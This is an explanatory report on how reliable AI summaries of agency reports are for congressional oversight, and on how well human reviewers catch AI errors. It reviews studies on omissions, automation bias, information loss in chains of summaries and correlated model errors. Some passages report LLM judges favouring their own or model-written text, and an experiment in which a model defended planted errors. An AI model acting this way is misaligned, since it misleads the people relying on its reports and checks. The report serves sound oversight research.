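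In fiscal 2025, CRS deployed an AI tool for its staff that summarizes public comments on proposed regulations and classifies their sentiment. Analysts can look up the comments themselves before they write anything for Congress, so the tool does not have to meet the standard for a published summary. First Branch Forecast reported that the Library has held back a bill text analysis tool developed by CRS from public release because it does not consider the tool "authoritative" enough.

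### Four kinds of error

A pass rate counts all errors equally, but some harm oversight more than others. The main kinds include fabrication, omission and distortion, which misreports something the source does contain. A lost caveat is a milder-looking distortion, in which the summary keeps a finding but drops the condition or doubt that came with it. The table shows how each might look in a summary of the missile report.

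| Error | What the report contains | What the summary contains | How an aide could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Nothing about a test in March | A successful flight test in March | Search the report for the test |
| Distortion | The contractor proposed a cheaper engine | The department approved a cheaper engine | Read the passage about the engine |
| Lost caveat | The missile reached its planned range in computer simulations | The missile reached its planned range | Read the passage about range |
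| Omission | A table showing a fourteen-month delay | Nothing about the delay | Read the whole report, or know to ask about delays |

A page number beside each sentence of the summary would help an aide quickly find fabrications, distortions and lost caveats, but not omissions. Omissions are therefore the most dangerous errors for an overseer who uses summaries to decide which reports to open, as the Senate staffer who read reports on ChatGPT's advice did. A member who quotes a made-up flight test at a hearing will be embarrassed, but the program's manager will correct the error on the spot. If the summary leaves out a delay and the member doesn't ask about it, a witness is unlikely to bring it up.

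A lost caveat can do similar harm. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes a way to measure a related problem, whether summaries of European Parliament debates preserve the reasoning. It uses five measures to compare the structure of the arguments in a debate with the structure in its summary. This would matter for hearings, where an official may support a program only if it passes a test. A summary that reports the support but omits the condition misrepresents the testimony.

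### Accurate sentences, missing finding

Suppose the missile report contains these facts. Eleven of the year's twelve flight tests met their objectives. The twelfth failed, and it was the only test against an evasive target, the kind the missile is meant to hit. Spending was within 2 percent of the budget. The contractor opened a second factory. A table on page 31 shows the first delivery delayed from March 2027 to May 2028.

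An LLM might summarize it this way:

> Eleven of twelve flight tests met their objectives this year. Spending stayed within 2 percent of the budget. The contractor opened a second factory to increase production. The department plans to deliver the first missiles once testing is complete.

Every sentence in the summary is true, so a grader who checked each one against the report would give it full marks. But the summary omits that the missile failed its only realistic test and was fourteen months late. A grader would fail the summary if they started from a list of questions it should answer, such as whether the delivery date had moved and what had gone wrong in testing.

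Something similar happened to Donfried's own testimony. Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI* (2026), an AI-written account of the June 25 hearing, covers the budget request, the size of CRS's staff and the number of bills, and reports that AI tools do not yet replace analysts' judgment. It also quotes Representative Stephanie Bice asking whether CRS might build its own LLM. It omits that, according to the committee's excerpts, Bice first said that CRS had tested six models and "they were not successful". It also omits that more than 97 percent of the AI summaries had failed, which was the headline of FedScoop's story.

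The account also calls the full committee a subcommittee, a small mistake that anyone can correct from the committee's website. The site hosting the account warns readers that AI makes mistakes and refers them to the video, but a reader who did not already know about the test would have had no particular reason to watch it. This one example does not show how often such omissions happen, and the software may have worked from only part of the recording.

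### Tests on long documents

The test closest to a committee's problem used court cases. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *GAVEL*, had 12 frontier models summarize legal cases, each of which could include many documents and exceed 100,000 tokens, or very roughly 75,000 words. The researchers scored each summary against a reference using a checklist of facts that a good summary should contain. They also scored facts outside the checklist and writing style, and collected 160 hours of human annotation to check whether their automated scoring was reliable.

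The models left out key information more often than they made things up, and they did worse as cases got longer. All handled simple items well, such as the date of filing, but had trouble with rare and complicated ones, such as settlements. This is discouraging for oversight because the facts a committee most needs from an annual report, such as a failed test or a schedule change, tend to be rare and may be scattered over several pages. The routine items are the budget and the number of missiles on order. A single forty-page report is much shorter than these cases, so a model should omit less of it. But an aide who loaded ten years of missile reports and the related audits would be giving the model about as much text as in the cases where Dou and colleagues saw models struggle.

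The newest evidence on omissions is from medicine. *OmitEHR* (2026), published in November, describes a program that looks for important facts missing from AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Its developers trained it on summaries clinicians wrote before LLMs were common, so that it could learn which sentences in a patient's record doctors tend to include. Two doctors then reviewed the omissions it flagged for 25 hospital stays. On average, at least one of the doctors agreed that 5.6 of the flagged omissions per summary mattered.

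When the researchers had an LLM look for omissions by a more expensive method, the doctors confirmed only 3.3 per summary. The number of omissions a test reports thus depends on how well the search is done, and even 5.6 may be too low, since the doctors judged only what the software had flagged. On the other hand, the rule for counting omissions was lenient, since just one of two doctors had to think an omission important.

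Doctors use these summaries much as committee members use an aide's summary, to make decisions without reading the whole file. CRS has many thousands of bill summaries written by people, which might be used to train a similar program to flag what an AI summary of a bill has missed. Committees would find it harder to train one for agency reports, because their aides' summaries are mostly internal.

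*Faithful by Design* (July 2026) provides contrary evidence. It covers AI summaries of clinical trials for several kinds of reader. A single annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The summaries scored worst on avoiding unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, because the three models regularly added statements that the annotator could not trace to the trial record. They averaged 2.29 on factual accuracy because numerical results were often imprecise or wrong. They scored better on avoiding selective reporting, averaging 2.71, although the models tended to present the results in a favorable light.

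An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, a model that explains a disease to patients may add correct background that is not in the trial record. But in a summary of an agency report, even a true addition is a problem, because a member of Congress who repeats it will attribute it to the agency.

### Using AI to check claims against a report

If LLMs could reliably compare claims with a source, Congress could use one model to check another's summary. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this ability for RAND, a policy research organization, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*. They built a set of claims about policy research reports and asked LLM systems to sort each claim into one of six categories, including unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies and reasonable inferences. The systems chose the right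 category 48 to 54 percent of the time.

This is far better than guessing, which would be right about 17 percent of the time if the six categories were equally common. A system gets no credit for labeling a partly inaccurate claim "unsupported," even though that label would warn an aide to look at the passage, so the result does not mean that half of all false claims got through. For checking summaries, it would be more useful to know how often a system accepts a bad claim as faithful. The researchers described their results as preliminary and tested baseline systems, which an office could improve with better instructions or search tools.

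The benchmark measures whether a claim matches a report, as the tests of summaries do in some form, so even a perfect score would not show that the report was true.

### Graders that ignore omissions

Many developers have LLMs grade summaries because human graders are slow and expensive. An LLM grader finds only what its instructions tell it to look for. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines AI-written notes of medical visits and reproduces the instructions from a working grading system, which say that information missing from the note is not an error and that the grader must not flag it. The study compares these instructions with a version that deletes this exclusion and another that tells the model to flag medically significant omissions.

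The original rule is defensible because a summary has to leave most things out, and a grader that flagged every absent detail would be useless. But a grader following that rule would give the four-sentence missile summary a perfect score, and an office that bought a summarizing tool based on such scores would know nothing about what the tool omits.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continued training of frontier models, includes a test on the same kind of document that CRS used. The models summarize 3,269 bills from Congress, and another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares each summary with a reference summary and scores accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and hallucination separately. Including completeness is an improvement, though the grader can notice a missing provision only if the reference summary mentions it or the grader finds it in the bill. These scores are hard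 to compare with CRS's pass rate, because a model could average nine out of ten on all five measures and still write very few summaries that CRS would publish.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Documents | Who judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedScoop on CRS, June 2026 | About 1,000 bills | CRS, by its own standards | Under 3 percent passed |
| Dou and colleagues, January 2026 | Long court cases | Automated scoring, checked against human annotation | More omissions than fabrications |
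| Abdurahaman and colleagues, April 2026 | Policy research reports | Comparison with prepared answers | 48 to 54 percent of claims sorted correctly |
| *Faithful by Design*, July 2026 | Clinical trial records | One annotator | Unsupported claims were the worst problem |
| *OmitEHR*, November 2026 | Hospital records | Two doctors | 5.6 important omissions per summary |

The tests disagree most on whether models mainly omit information or mainly add it. Source length and audience probably explain part of the difference, since a model condensing a court case of many documents has to discard nearly everything, while one explaining a trial to a new audience has reasons to add. But audience doesn't fully explain the additions, because unsupported claims appeared in the trial summaries whatever the audience. The court case test deserves more weight because it covered 12 models instead of three and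 did not depend on one person's judgment. The hospital study can't settle the disagreement because it looked only for omissions.

Whether an AI summary is good enough depends at least as much on the standard it must meet as on the document. CRS considers whether it can put its name on a summary, and a single fault can be enough to reject it. An aide deciding which of thirty reports to read first can use a much less reliable one. First Branch Forecast reported that Charlotte Lee, who worked on the House's Comparative Print Suite, suggested to a House subcommittee that the Library could follow the Suite's example and let users resolve whatever a system is unsure of. That approach works for errors the system can flag as uncertain, but a model that has overlooked the delay on page 31 would not flag it.

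Tests of LLMs also go out of date quickly. CJR's *I tested how well AI tools work for journalism* evaluated four tools, including ChatGPT running GPT-4o, on summaries of local government meetings in 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month the article appeared. The CRS figure comes from tests of models up to two years old. Newer models may well invent and miss less, but doctors in the hospital study, published in November 2026, still confirmed several important omissions per summary, so an office cannot assume that an upgrade has solved the problem.

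## Experiments on how well people check AI output

AI policies usually promise a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the machine's output before anyone relies on it. The Pentagon reportedly expects its staff to do this, and Representative Luna told her staff to double-check what chatbots wrote. Psychologists have tested such reviewers since the 1990s. Reviewers catch many errors in plain view, but they often miss what the machine left out.

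### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students steered a simple flight simulator with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that prompted them when an event needed a response. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges never did.

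The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed those events 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong prompt that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 65 percent of the time. The aid still helped overall. Students who had it handled 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for the others. The students had the gauges in front of them, whereas a congressional staff member who reads an AI summary may never open the report. A committee could do better work on average with AI summaries and still miss whatever the summaries leave out.

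Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a simulated flight described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. The pilots wrote afterward that the warning alone was not enough to act on.

Skitka's group then tried several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each prompt or telling students that they must check every prompt. Explaining automation bias to them cut the number of wrong prompts they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it didn't help them catch events the aid failed to mention. Telling people to double-check, as most offices do, is therefore one of the weaker remedies. According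 to Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey also reported that the bias persists after training and instructions to verify.

### Public officials and convenient advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for two biases in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer especially to machines, the first group should have followed the prediction more often than the second.

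Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's, either in the first experiment, with 605 people, or in the second, with 904. The second also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits their prejudices.

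The third experiment, the only one to use civil servants (1,345 of them), found neither bias. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to handle childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

These results conflict with Skitka's less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Skitka compared people who had a machine's help with people who had none, while the Dutch experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in an expert. An official who accepts bad advice equally from a machine and an expert shows no automation bias in the Dutch design. These experiments did not test a partisan version of selective adherence, but it is plausible in Congress, where an aide might question a summary that makes a disliked agency look good and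 accept one that makes it look bad.

### Checking an LLM's answers against a source

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested three ways of helping people check AI answers. They recruited 162 members of the public online and gave each 15 answers to questions about three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong but plausible. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that a keyword search matched most closely to the answer, and the third saw an LLM's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong.

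| What the reviewer saw | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 72% | 74% |
| Three passages from the article | 33 | 65% | 81% |
| An LLM's explanation | 25 | 87% | 40% |

The last column is calculated from the published averages for acceptance and accuracy. Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, at 81 to 86 percent, because most answers were right and a reviewer who accepted nearly everything was usually correct. The groups differed only on the wrong answers, where the explanation group did worse than the full-article group by 1.18 standard deviations, a large effect. Yet all three groups were about equally confident in their judgments.

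This is a reason not to have one chatbot explain another's summary to a busy aide, though the experiment may overstate the danger. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, and an LLM told to look for mistakes might help more. Their reviewers also had little at stake. Passages worked well for checking short answers. For lists and summaries, reviewers were most accurate with the full article, although its lead over the passages was not statistically significant. None of the planted errors was an omission, which a passage chosen because it matches a summary's wording would be unlikely to reveal.

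How well people catch errors depends as much on the type of error as on their tools. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The figures were presented as AI output, but the researchers had written them. People caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted as a company's emissions. An aide would probably notice a missile delivery date of 2082, but might not notice that the summary counts a test as successful whenever the missile left the launcher.

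Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer figures when they had to enter the correct value for each one they rejected. Requiring extra work from people who report problems can thus discourage reporting. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts, though fewer than half of the participants answered the survey on attitudes. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence.

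People check AI output less outside the laboratory, by their own account. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees said they trusted AI output without checking it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. In an EY survey, fewer than one in three users said they verified AI content. These surveys include many tasks where an error would hardly matter, so people might check hearing memos more often.

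### Citations that nobody opens

A summary can seem to cite a source without giving the reader anything to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes wording that suggests authority, such as "according to the agency's official notice", from a link to the notice itself. Links help only if readers use them, and they can make readers less careful.

In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people asked an LLM questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, and the researchers had picked others at random from earlier queries. Citations raised people's trust in the answers even when they were random. People who opened a citation reported less trust, but the experiment can't show whether opening it revealed a problem or whether distrustful people were more likely to look.

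*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more favorable result. Its 308 participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, although an earlier study had found that people rarely click on source links. The two experiments measured different things, and a person can report more trust in an answer with sources while still being better able to reject a false one. But LLMs sometimes misrepresent or invent sources, as *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes, so page numbers like those in Florman's bill summaries protect only readers who look them up.

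### What makes checking better

Researchers have studied accountability the longest. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students had to identify targets with an unreliable aid. They made more errors when the aid was right 60 percent of the time than when it was right 80 percent of the time, but accountability eliminated the difference.

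Professionals may respond less to accountability that someone imposes on them, such as a signature on a cover letter. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, told some airline pilots they would have to answer for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* also reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. These comparisons can't show that the feeling caused the checking, since careful people may feel more responsible.

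Evidence on time is less direct. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase reliance on a machine's advice. Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the task made fewer errors after controlling for other factors, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Extra time probably helps only people who know what to look for.

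Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but experts still miss many of them. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80 percent of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and 46 percent among the most experienced.

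Forming a view before seeing the machine's answer can also reduce overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people make decisions about food with advice from an AI system. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These requirements reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Offices that let staff choose their own tools will probably end up with few that have such requirements.

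### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks policymakers have promised more than human reviewers can deliver. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms, meaning that a person exercises judgment when an algorithm produces a result. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and an agency can satisfy them by having someone click "approve". Others let officials overrule the algorithm, but officials often overrule it when it is right. The strictest demand "meaningful" review without defining it, and count on reviewers to understand the system and avoid depending on it. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't do this reliably. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many matches from a facial recognition system to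 be correct as actually were.

Green argues that a rule people cannot carry out may be worse than no rule, because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame from the leaders who adopted the system to the junior employees who use it. If an unchecked missile report contained an invented flight test, the department could cite its review policy and blame the employee who was supposed to apply it. Green would instead require an agency, before using a system, to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed human review works, and win public approval.

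The best counterexample comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scored the risk to children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that when the system displayed incorrect scores, hotline workers were less likely to follow them than correct ones, even though overriding the system could require a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges this evidence but gives more weight to studies in which errors misled experts. The workers may have succeeded because they could compare the score with the caller's account.

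Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, that nobody can check when making the decision. His argument is weaker for AI summaries, because an aide can check whether a report mentions a March flight test. People caught about three-quarters of wrong answers when they had the article in front of them. The argument applies more strongly to a committee judging the agency's report without the test logs. The program office has the logs, so human review could work there if the reviewer had the time and a reason to open them.

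### An aide with an hour before the hearing

Suppose an aide has an AI summary of the missile report and an hour until the hearing. Checking a dozen sentences would take about ten minutes at the 46 seconds per answer that reviewers with the full article needed, or perhaps twenty with a forty-page report. Reading the whole report would take about 80 minutes at an ordinary pace. The aide has time to check most of the summary but not to read everything it might have left out. Writing down a few questions before opening the summary, such as whether the delivery date has moved, would give the aide something to search for.

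Time pressure and limited knowledge of missiles make it harder for this aide to check the AI's output. But an aide whose boss is about to speak in public has more reason to be careful than a paid volunteer in an online experiment. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, because no published experiment appears to have tested congressional staff.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted eleven errors in an LLM's summary of an article, instructed the model to stand by them if challenged, and counted how many ended up in participants' own summaries. CRS could run the same test on committee staff volunteers, using old agency reports, and could also leave a few important facts out of the LLM's summaries to see whether anyone noticed.

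## What happens when AI reads text written by AI

Checking an AI summary against an agency's report does not show whether the report is true, and a second model that only rereads the report cannot show this either. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, explains why. Experiments on LLMs suggest that a chain of models will often do worse than the best the theory allows.

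### The limit on what a summary can hold

If a model writes a summary from the report alone, the summary cannot hold more information about the underlying record than the report does. This is a case of the data processing inequality:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), for a chain X → Y → Z

X is the underlying record, such as the missile program's test logs and schedules. Y is the report the agency writes from the record, and Z is the summary a model writes from the report. I(X; Y) is the mutual information between the record and the report, which measures how much the report reduces a reader's uncertainty about the record. I(X; Z) is the same quantity for the summary. Mutual information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The arrows mean that the record affects the summary only through the report.

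The proof is short. One can split the information that the report and summary together hold about the record in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(X; Z | Y) is the information about the record that the summary adds for someone who already has the report. In this chain, that term is zero. The last term, I(X; Y | Z), is what the report adds for someone who has only the summary, and it cannot be negative. I(X; Y) is therefore at least as large as I(X; Z), and the two are equal only if the summary keeps all of the report's information about the record.

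The limit does not apply if the model has another source. Its training data may have included news about the missile, or it may search the web, and the summary could then include a true fact that the report leaves out.

The inequality also leaves out effort, since an aide with a good one-page summary knows more than an aide with an unread report.

### A worked example

Suppose a program has a 50 percent chance of being in trouble. If it is, the agency's report includes a warning 80 percent of the time. If it is not, the report includes a mistaken warning 10 percent of the time. An AI summary of the report keeps a warning 90 percent of the time and never adds one.

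An aide who reads the whole report will find no warning for 20 percent of troubled programs and 90 percent of sound ones. If there is no warning, the chance of trouble is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or 18 percent. The summary includes a warning for 72 percent of troubled programs (0.8 × 0.9) and 9 percent of sound ones. If there is no warning in the summary, the chance of trouble is 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.91), or 24 percent.

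Suppose an auditor also goes through the program's files and finds half of all trouble, whether or not the report mentions it, with no false alarms. If the summary has no warning and the auditor finds nothing, the chance of trouble falls to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.91), or 13 percent.

| What the aide has | Chance of trouble if there is no warning | Information about whether the program is in trouble |
|---|---|---|
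| Nothing | 50% | 0 bits |
| The summary | 24% | 0.33 bits |
| The whole report | 18% | 0.40 bits |
| The summary, plus a second model that rereads the report and restores every lost warning | 18% | 0.40 bits |
| The summary, plus the auditor's check | 13% | 0.54 bits |

A second model that reads only the report can at best bring the aide back to 18 percent. The auditor can do better because the inequality does not limit information that comes from outside the report.

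The auditor in this example is not especially good. Without a report or summary, a clean result from this auditor would leave a 33 percent chance of trouble, which is higher than with either document alone. The check helps because the auditor's misses are independent of the agency's. These numbers are invented, and a weaker check would help less, but a summary made only from the report can't contain more information than the report, whatever the numbers.

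### Models that favor model-written text

In the example, the summary loses some warnings at random, but real models also respond to how a text is written. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, borrowed a design from studies of hiring discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under different names. They gave an LLM two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by an LLM, and asked it to recommend one to a client or for a literature review. They showed the model each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

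The version published in 2025 covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models both wrote descriptions and chose between them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt its results from 21,828 valid choices. The models preferred products described by GPT-4 over the same products described by a person 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges did so 36 percent of the time. Because the prompt asked about the products, the models were in effect treating writing style as evidence of a better product.

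The result for scientific papers is harder to interpret because, in the 2024 version, a small group of research assistants also leaned toward GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 60 percent of the time. Laurito and colleagues accepted that LLMs may write better abstracts.

Żatuchin then tested whether each model favored its own text beyond the general preference for LLM text. The extra preference was about two percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the data would probably have revealed one of three and a half points or more. An office therefore cannot count on avoiding the bias by using one company's model to read reports that another company's model drafted. The Pentagon's platform and the House also both offer ChatGPT and Gemini, so the same product could draft a report and read it.

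Earlier work put more weight on self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues tested three models on summaries and linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognize its own writing. Later studies that Żatuchin reviews point to familiarity as an explanation. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to text that was predictable to them, whoever wrote it, and rewriting two answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half.

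Self-preference is clearer when models grade answers to questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside models did. Telling the models who had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8 percent, so hiding the names would be a weak safeguard. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models and found that the more capable ones were no fairer to others' work.

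Some of this bias may arise because a weak judge that cannot tell which of two answers is right picks its own by default. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each model with others of similar ability. The correction removed nearly all of the measured self-preference on a set of math problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed a statistically significant self-preference on a broad multiple-choice test.

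The studies are easier to reconcile if self-preference is partly a model agreeing with its own claims. A model that grades its own answer to a medical question is grading claims it already rates as correct. But two descriptions of the same toaster draw on the same facts, so there is little to agree or disagree about. Żatuchin makes a similar point about an older experiment in which models favored background passages they had written themselves.

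Most of the product experiment used models from the GPT-4 generation, but newer models still have the problem. In November, Hong (2026) reported on six recent models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The research group Epoch AI had tested them on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

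This bias matters most when a committee uses AI to rank or weigh documents, because summarizing a single report involves no choice between authors. Suppose a model decides which of thirty submissions an aide should read first, and one is a blunt, badly organized letter from an engineer at the test range who says the missile is late. The model may rank the letter below a smooth agency report for reasons unrelated to the missile. The evidence for this bias comes from products and papers, so applying it to official documents is an extrapolation, but Noveck's plan to have AI sort the public's evidence for hearings would depend on models not ranking submissions this way.

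The order in which a model sees two texts can matter as much as their style. In the runs of the product, paper and film tests that recorded position, order alone typically decided about 40 percent of the items, and one model chose the second text nine times in ten. An office that ranks documents with AI could at least shuffle them and rank them again.

A document can also carry text meant to sway the model reading it.

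### Errors that different models share

Having another company's model check a report provides a separate check, like the one in the worked example, only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models' answers to about 14,000. Two good models will agree on right answers, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong option.

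In the set of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random mistakes would have matched a third of the time. In the larger set, mistakes matched 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong option more than 99 percent of the time.

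Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If the Pentagon and a committee both switch to more accurate models, each model will make fewer mistakes, but the two may have a larger share of their remaining mistakes in common.

This also distorts grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

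Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. People also fall for the same tempting wrong answers, and a mistake in the answer key would make every model that answered correctly appear to share an error. The study does not show that two models share more errors than two analysts trained in the same office. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from reading a report on a missile.

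Shared errors can undo most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose the auditor in the worked example is replaced by a model that also finds half of all troubled programs, but only ones the agency had already warned about. If neither the summary nor the model raises a warning, the chance of trouble is 20 percent, compared with 13 percent with the auditor. The aide would still have done better to read the report than to rely on the summary and the model.

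### Summaries of summaries

A finding from a test range may be condensed several times before a member hears it, in a status update, the agency's draft, a version for the official who signs, the committee aide's summary and a page of talking points. In the worked example, a warning would still be present after three successive AI summaries 73 percent of the time. If the third summary contained no warning, the chance of trouble would be 31 percent, compared with 24 percent if there had been only one summary and it contained no warning.

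Rewriting can also change what a passage means. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small LLMs translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times, and checked how many of the original facts remained. They used 150 texts from each of three collections. The translations lost facts slowly when the other language was French, German or Dutch. For news articles, they lost facts four to five times as fast through Thai as through French.

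In the original version of one article, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell and wrote off a passing £50,000 car. After ten rounds of translation into Thai and back, a bus received the fine, in dollars. After a hundred rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for hitting a rock, and there was an explosion.

No report to Congress goes through a hundred translations, and the models were small ones from 2024 or earlier. The second round of the same example is more relevant. The text still read like the same story, but the slabs had become one slab, and the car was damaged instead of written off. An aide would not notice changes of that size in a summary. Mohamed and colleagues slowed the drift with stricter instructions and less randomness in the model's output, but could not stop it. Mixing two models in a chain gave no reliable protection either. With French as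 the other language, the pair did slightly worse than either model alone.

Drift is worse for oversight if it runs in one direction. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes chains in which a model repeatedly paraphrased medical text, and a growing share of the results expressed more certainty than the source. In some other chains, the wording stabilized. An agency's statement that the missile may be ready by May 2028 could reach a member's talking points without the "may", even if no single rewrite contained an obvious error.

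People also lose information when they summarize summaries. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) reports an experiment in which people summarized other people's summaries of scientific papers. These kept fewer key phrases than summaries in a control group. The losses were greatest for a study's outcomes and conclusions, while minor details moved to the front. Congress had chains of summaries long before it had AI, so a chain of models should be compared with the chain of busy people it replaces. However, AI makes it easy to add another summary to the chain.

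An office can avoid much of this loss by writing each version from the original report instead of from the previous summary. LLMs make this easier than it used to be, because rereading forty pages takes a model very little time.

### When the model also has the data

The limit on summaries does not apply to a model that has the test logs as well as the report. It could check each date, cost and test result in the missile report against the program's files and list every mismatch, with the page in the report and the line in the log. A person would then look only at the mismatches. An aide with enough time and access could do the same for one report, but there aren't enough aides to do it for thousands.

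Suppose Congress had the files behind 1,400 reports, and 140 of the reports contradicted their files somewhere. A model that caught 80 percent of these and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest would produce 175 flags, 112 of them real. At half an hour per flag, one person could check them all in about 88 hours, a little over two working weeks. The model would miss the other 28 contradictory reports, but without it the committees would probably have compared almost none of the 1,400 with the files.

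Most of the evidence that models can cross-check reports is indirect. In October, Epoch AI gave six leading models one attempt at each of 11 tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models did well on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that required broader judgment, such as interpreting results. In Epoch's November round, according to Hong, two Claude models matched a contractor's work at analyzing a data center. Checking a delivery date against a schedule is a clearly defined task, but deciding whether a delay should worry Congress takes broader judgment. In RAND's test, LLM systems correctly categorized only about half of the claims about policy reports.

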